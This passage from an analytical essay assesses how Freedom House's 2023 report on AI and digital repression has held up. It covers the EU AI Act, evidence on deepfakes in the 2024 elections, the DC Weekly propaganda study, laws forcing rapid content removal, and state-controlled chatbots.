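| Ban on predictive policing | Parliament, June 2023 | A ban on predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or traits |
| Ban on AI in facial recognition | Parliament, June 2023, in part | A ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping, and limits on other uses |

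The report came out on 4 October 2023, so it could not have influenced the bans that were already in the drafts by June. It could only have influenced later changes, and the most prominent of these went against Freedom House's advice. Parliament had wanted to ban all real-time biometric identification in public places, but the December deal let police use it for certain purposes, such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks.

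Rights campaigners were disappointed with the result. On the day of Parliament's vote, Mher Hakobyan, Amnesty's adviser on AI, said the law "fails to take basic human rights principles on board" (Amnesty International, *EU*, 2024).

Given the dates, the report could still have had a more modest influence. It might have helped someone keep the impact assessments or the partial ban on predictive policing in the Act. Testimony from a negotiator, or a document from the talks that refers to the report, would be evidence of this. Without either, the argument that the Act shares with the report does not establish that the report had an effect.

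According to Freedom House, Shahbaz, who co-wrote the report, joined an online discussion about digital authoritarianism with Svenja Hahn, a member of the European Parliament. The EU's Capacity4dev website, where people working in international development share knowledge, has a library entry that summarises the report's AI findings, including the anomalous figure of 21 countries for automated removal. Neither the discussion nor the entry connects the report with a clause of the Act.

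### Later work on AI and repression

In May 2024, two months after its vote on the Act, the European Parliament published a study much closer to Freedom House's subject. *Artificial intelligence (AI) and human rights*, written by H. Akın Ünver for the subcommittee on human rights, analyses AI as "a weapon of repression". A summary by CADE, a digital policy project for civil society groups, titled *Artificial intelligence and human rights*, lists case studies of China, Russia, Iran, Egypt and Ethiopia. Ünver also discussed domestic surveillance in the United States and European companies whose tools authoritarian governments later used.

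The shared subject does not show that Ünver drew on Freedom House's report. Even if Ünver had cited it, the report could not have influenced Parliament's vote on the Act through this analysis, because the vote took place before the analysis appeared. Ünver recommended other policies for the future, including sanctions, tighter export controls on surveillance technology, and more support for human rights defenders.

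Researchers outside government also referred to the 2023 report. Feldstein's *New Digital Dilemmas*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, links to it near the beginning. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026), a more recent paper for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, does not cite it. The paper examines how governments use AI against critics who live abroad. The Center is a digital rights group that works on the legal protection of civil society.

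Harrison and Wisniak repeatedly cited Ünver's analysis, for example on facial recognition cameras in Moscow and an Egyptian system that scanned social media for 26 topics. They also used Freedom House's research on transnational repression, the pursuit of critics across borders. In one note, they credited a list of the methods used in such repression to the 2025 edition of *Freedom on the Net*, but the attached reference is to a 2021 work by Schenkkan and Linzer.

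The paper also described the pro-Chinese Synthesia videos, but its source was Graphika, as it had been for Freedom House, so the shared example does not show that the report influenced the paper. But one paper on a specialised subject cannot show that digital rights groups in general had stopped using the 2023 report.

Harrison and Wisniak also criticised the AI Act's exemption for AI used for national security, a term that governments can interpret broadly, and the Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay the duties for high-risk systems. Both affect what Freedom House had requested. The delay has since become law, and the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They include the fundamental rights impact assessments that Freedom House described in 2023 as a minimum.

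## How well the evidence on generative AI has held up

Freedom House warned that people were already using generative AI to distort political information, that the technology would make disinformation campaigns larger or cheaper, and that this would damage public debate. Its count of 16 countries where people had used the technology this way supports only the first claim, since a single fabricated clip was enough for a country to be counted.

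Freedom House's claims about scale and harm were mostly forecasts. Funk and colleagues wrote that networks of progovernment commentators would "undoubtedly" rely more on AI tools in the coming years, and that the dangers of AI-assisted campaigns would "skyrocket" as people found ways around chatbots' safeguards. They also argued that even an obvious or quickly exposed fake does harm, by weakening trust in democracy and drowning out reliable reporting. This argument is hard to test, because a fake that fools nobody would not count against it.

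The security expert Bruce Schneier raised a similar worry in *Political Disinformation and AI* (2023), arguing that tools like ChatGPT would let many more countries afford foreign influence campaigns. He described "persona bots", accounts that post about an invented everyday life and only occasionally mention politics. One such account would have almost no influence, but thousands might have a lot. He also thought that distributing propaganda was harder than writing it, because a campaign needs fake accounts to post its material and more accounts to spread it.

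### The argument that the fears were overblown

The problem of distribution is central to the best-known sceptical reply, which appeared in the same month as Freedom House's report. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were "overblown". They were answering a general claim made in news articles and research papers, and did not discuss Freedom House. They considered whether AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it more closely to individual readers.

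On quantity, they argued that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories are already plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads very few of them. Most are read by a small, active group who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and who can already find as much as they want. Because people have limited time to read, additional false articles would mostly compete with existing ones.

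Better fakes would face a similar limit, because most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would rarely see the fakes. AI can also help journalists improve reliable news. Simon and colleagues cited an estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content for misinformation to gain the upper hand. On personalised messages, they noted that AI does not make it cheaper to reach the chosen person, and that political advertising has small effects even when carefully targeted. They also doubted that the liar's dividend depends on AI. Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" recording years before generative AI became widely available.

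Simon and colleagues acknowledged that most of their evidence came from wealthy democracies with competitive media. They could not rule out that generative AI would do more harm elsewhere, though they thought it might also do more good. This seriously limits how far their argument applies to Freedom House's report, which covers many repressive states. Readers cannot rely on mainstream news where the government controls it or blocks the alternatives. Distribution is also not much of an obstacle for a government with its own broadcasters. In Venezuela, for example, the House of News videos reached state television.

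But a government with that much control can spread falsehoods without AI. In Venezuela, the synthetic presenters mainly added the appearance of an independent international channel. That may be useful to a government, but it is a much smaller change than Freedom House forecast.

The Chinese Embassy's reply to VOA defended China's general reputation and did not address either AI count. Someone could also object that Freedom House's country scores depend on the judgement of analysts and staff. That would matter for the rankings, but much less for the AI counts, which Freedom House compiled separately.

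### Evidence from the 2024 elections

The many elections of 2024 were an early test of the forecasts. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of political AI use in elections around the world. They had already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse, so they were partly checking their own forecast.

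In 39 cases they found no intent to deceive. Some candidates openly used AI to translate speeches, for example, and one who had lost his voice to laryngitis used an AI clone of his voice to talk to voters. Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to report on the government without showing their own faces, the reverse of what state media had done with House of News.

The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams. For each, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making something similar with a photo editor, video editor or voice actor would cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also found that simpler fakes, such as misleadingly edited videos, were far more common. In the United States, the News Literacy Project recorded seven times as many of these "cheap fakes" as AI-generated items. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were more than 20 times as common as deepfakes.

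One of the 78 cases in WIRED's database was a video with a hired actor, wrongly labelled as AI. The error shows that a count like Freedom House's can be too high as well as too low.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that the database might be missing many cases. They also thought their argument about demand applied best to close, polarised races in which the main parties could reach voters equally well. That description does not fit elections in several countries that Freedom House covers, where the government imprisons the opposition's leaders or blocks its websites.

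Freedom House reached a similar conclusion about elections. *The Struggle for Trust Online* (Funk, Vesteinsson and Baker, 2024), the main essay of the next edition, reported that people had frequently used generative AI to create false and misleading content between June 2023 and May 2024. In Rwanda, for example, a network of accounts spread AI-generated messages and images supporting President Paul Kagame before the July 2024 election. But the essay said the technology did "not yet seem to have dramatically enhanced the impact of influence operations", and that the available evidence suggested a minimal effect on election results. It cited OpenAI's report of disrupting campaigns linked to China, Iran, Israel and Russia that had used ChatGPT but gained little reach.

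This was a substantial qualification of the warning, made just one year earlier, that AI would "supercharge" disinformation. It is more credible because Freedom House had reasons to defend its earlier forecast. Funk and colleagues added that researchers had great difficulty detecting such campaigns and identifying AI within them. The evidence of small effects therefore comes mainly from discovered campaigns, and a more successful one might have escaped notice.

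Brookings, a research institute in Washington, criticised both sides, citing the same lack of evidence. Its *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* said that the worst predictions had not come true, but that there was too little data to settle the question and it was too early to declare, as Kapoor and Narayanan did in their title, that "political misinformation is not an AI problem".

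Researchers also disagree about why deceptive deepfakes were less common than people had feared. Simon and colleagues, like Kapoor and Narayanan, emphasised demand and the cost of distribution. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), the influencers and political consultants who make AI content often make its use obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because hidden or hostile fakes could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. If this is right, the restraint depends on laws and public opinion, so it would give less protection against an anonymous foreign operator or a government that controls its own courts.

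Opposition movements also used AI to get around repression. While Imran Khan was in prison, his party had an AI avatar deliver speeches he had written, and the Belarusian opposition invented an AI candidate that could speak to voters without risk of arrest. Both cases suggest that generative AI does not necessarily benefit whoever is in power. In Pakistan, however, users had trouble accessing the internet during the party's virtual rallies, so the authorities' older methods of repression still worked.

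### A propaganda site before and after AI

Evidence that AI can enlarge a disinformation campaign comes from a study of a single website, DC Weekly. The study, *Generative propaganda* by Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (PNAS Nexus, 2025), has the same title as the other 2025 paper. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University had exposed DC Weekly, supposedly an American news site, as part of a Russian influence operation in December 2023. Its journalists did not exist, and most of its articles came from other outlets.

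Until 20 September 2023, the site's operators copied articles almost word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. They then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes. These included a statement that GPT-3 had generated the article and descriptions of the slant the operators wanted, such as a cynical tone towards NATO and the US government.

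The change let Wack and colleagues compare the same operation before and after it adopted AI. They collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so they used the earlier, busier months as their baseline to avoid exaggerating AI's effect.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per day, relative to the busier months before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
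| Average mix of topics within an article (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Score for mentioning guns, June and October | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime, June and October | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news, June and October | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The entropy measure is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the proportion of an article that belongs to topic i, out of 28 topics. It is zero if an article has only one topic and rises as the article divides more evenly among several. The researchers took the increase to mean that the site covered a wider range of subjects. However, an average over separate articles measures how mixed each article was, so the operators' wider choice of sources is better evidence that the site's range grew. The Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023 also changed the news, but the increases in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for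 mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

The researchers then tested whether the extra output had made the articles less convincing. They showed American adults articles about the war in Ukraine from a set of 20, half published before the site switched to AI and half after, and analysed 880 people's responses. Both groups of articles made readers more likely to agree with the main argument. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers rated the site about equally credible in both periods. AI therefore let the operators publish more without a detectable loss of persuasiveness, but it did not make individual articles more persuasive.

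This supports Freedom House's forecast about larger campaigns more strongly than any case in the 2023 report does. It supports the forecast about cheaper campaigns only indirectly, because Wack and colleagues did not know what the operators spent. They also could not rule out that something else, such as staffing, changed at the site when it adopted AI. The survey experiment gave readers the articles, so it does not show how many people would have found them on their own.

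The study also shows a use of AI that Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates leave out. DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, including one that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of Congress, repeated that story on social media. The site probably ran AI-rewritten news mainly to make the pages around such stories look genuine. Hiring someone to fake one video costs a few hundred dollars, but rewriting thousands of articles by hand would take a large staff. Copying articles had also been easy, but anyone could trace the copied text with a search engine. The AI versions were harder to trace that way because they no longer matched their originals.

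### Wider use since 2024

By 2025, Freedom House was again making a stronger claim about scale and cost. Vesteinsson and Baker (2025) wrote in *An Uncertain Future for the Global Internet* that AI had helped automate influence operations, "lowering their cost and increasing their efficiency". Before Ghana's December 2024 election, automated accounts published posts written with ChatGPT that promoted the ruling party. This is close to what Schneier had feared, except that the accounts did not have invented everyday lives. Vesteinsson and Baker also reported that imitation news sites often used AI to produce large amounts of content, as DC Weekly had done.

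The evidence of harm was still weak. Vesteinsson and Baker wrote that AI-generated posts from government-linked influencers in India and Pakistan had drowned out reliable news after the April 2025 attack in Kashmir, but they gave no measurement of what people saw or believed. They also reported that the score for manipulation of online information had fallen more consistently than any other over 15 years, but the decline began long before ChatGPT.

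Generative AI also became common in American political advertising. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that this sum was more than 3,000 times what campaigns had spent on such ads in the 2024 election cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The multiple is so large partly because it implies that campaigns spent very little in 2024, less than about $62,000.

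These figures confirm that political use has grown, but they are not evidence of state repression. They cover advertising by competing campaigns in a democracy, and an ad can use AI without deceiving anyone. The category is also broad. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reported that the Wesleyan Media Project counted 220 ads made "at least in part" with AI. The $187 million was the cost of promoting the ads, which fits the sceptics' point that reaching people remains expensive even when production is cheap.

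Voters often had no way of knowing that an ad used AI. More than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

### Laws on automated removal

The count of 22 countries rests on legal texts, so it does not face the same doubts. Freedom House could establish that a government had adopted a removal deadline without having to detect AI in a video or identify who made it. People can still disagree about which deadlines are short enough to push companies to automate, but they can read the law and judge for themselves.

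However, a law does not show how much content automated systems removed. Some of the examples do show companies obeying governments. Vietnamese authorities reportedly compelled Meta to remove all criticism of certain Communist Party officials. In early 2024, India's information ministry ordered X and Instagram to hide accounts that had mobilised people for a farmers' protest movement, and both platforms hid them from users in India. Freedom House did not establish whether employees or software carried out either order, so these examples are evidence of censorship but do not show that it was automated.

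Better evidence would include the number of orders each platform received, how quickly it complied, and how often its software removed lawful posts. Mistakes are likely because automated systems are less reliable with slang and languages other than English, as Funk and colleagues noted in 2023. But outside researchers have lost access to data. X banned almost all automated collection of posts in September 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024.

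Legal pressure on platforms in India has since increased. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, reported that India had cut the deadline for platforms to remove content flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three. A company handling many notices would find it very hard to meet it with human reviewers alone. Civil society groups warned that platforms might remove legitimate journalism and satire to avoid penalties.

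The same Indian rules require prominent labels on AI-generated content. Freedom House had asked for labels to protect the public from deception, but India introduced them together with a stronger censorship power. Mexican authorities arrested two online journalists under a law against certain uses of AI-generated images and voices, even though the law exempts journalism. Freedom House wrote in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) that narrow rules on AI content addressed real problems, but that officials had abused some of them to restrict expression.

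Changes in Freedom House's methods make comparisons between the 2023 and 2026 editions less reliable. After Freedom House lost US government funding, it could no longer work with local researchers in every country. Hendrix and Jahangir wrote that it now relies on summaries by its own staff and consults independent experts on only some countries. Differences between the two editions could therefore partly reflect a change in who did the research.

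### Censorship in chatbots

Freedom House's warning about chatbots was more balanced than its forecasts about disinformation. Funk and colleagues wrote in 2023 that chatbots trained on the global internet might give people in closed countries indirect access to censored information. They expected more governments to respond by making chatbots reinforce existing controls. Vietnamese officials had already warned citizens against ChatGPT. China required companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, as the Communist Party defined those terms, and Chinese chatbots repeated the Party's claims about Taiwan.

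Governments have since sought more control over AI models, as Freedom House predicted. Vesteinsson and Baker described a trend towards "AI sovereignty", the idea that a state should keep significant control over the models, data and computing power its people use. In June 2025, Russia and Belarus launched a plan for AI based on "fundamental and traditional values". Iran announced a national AI platform that, according to one of its senior scientists, could keep working if the country lost its connection to the global internet. In Thailand, which heavily censors criticism of the monarchy, a state agency released a language model trained to understand local culture.

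These projects show what governments want, but not how the resulting chatbots answer political questions. Vesteinsson and Baker wrote only that such models "may" incorporate censorship. They were more definite about China and Vietnam, where they said the rules required chatbots to follow the Party line. However, they based this on earlier Freedom House research, so it does not independently confirm the 2023 warning.

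A direct test would put the same questions to Chinese and foreign chatbots in several languages, and would count refusals separately from false answers. A user whose chatbot refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere, but a fluent false answer gives no warning. A chatbot that often gave false answers could therefore censor more effectively than one that simply refused.
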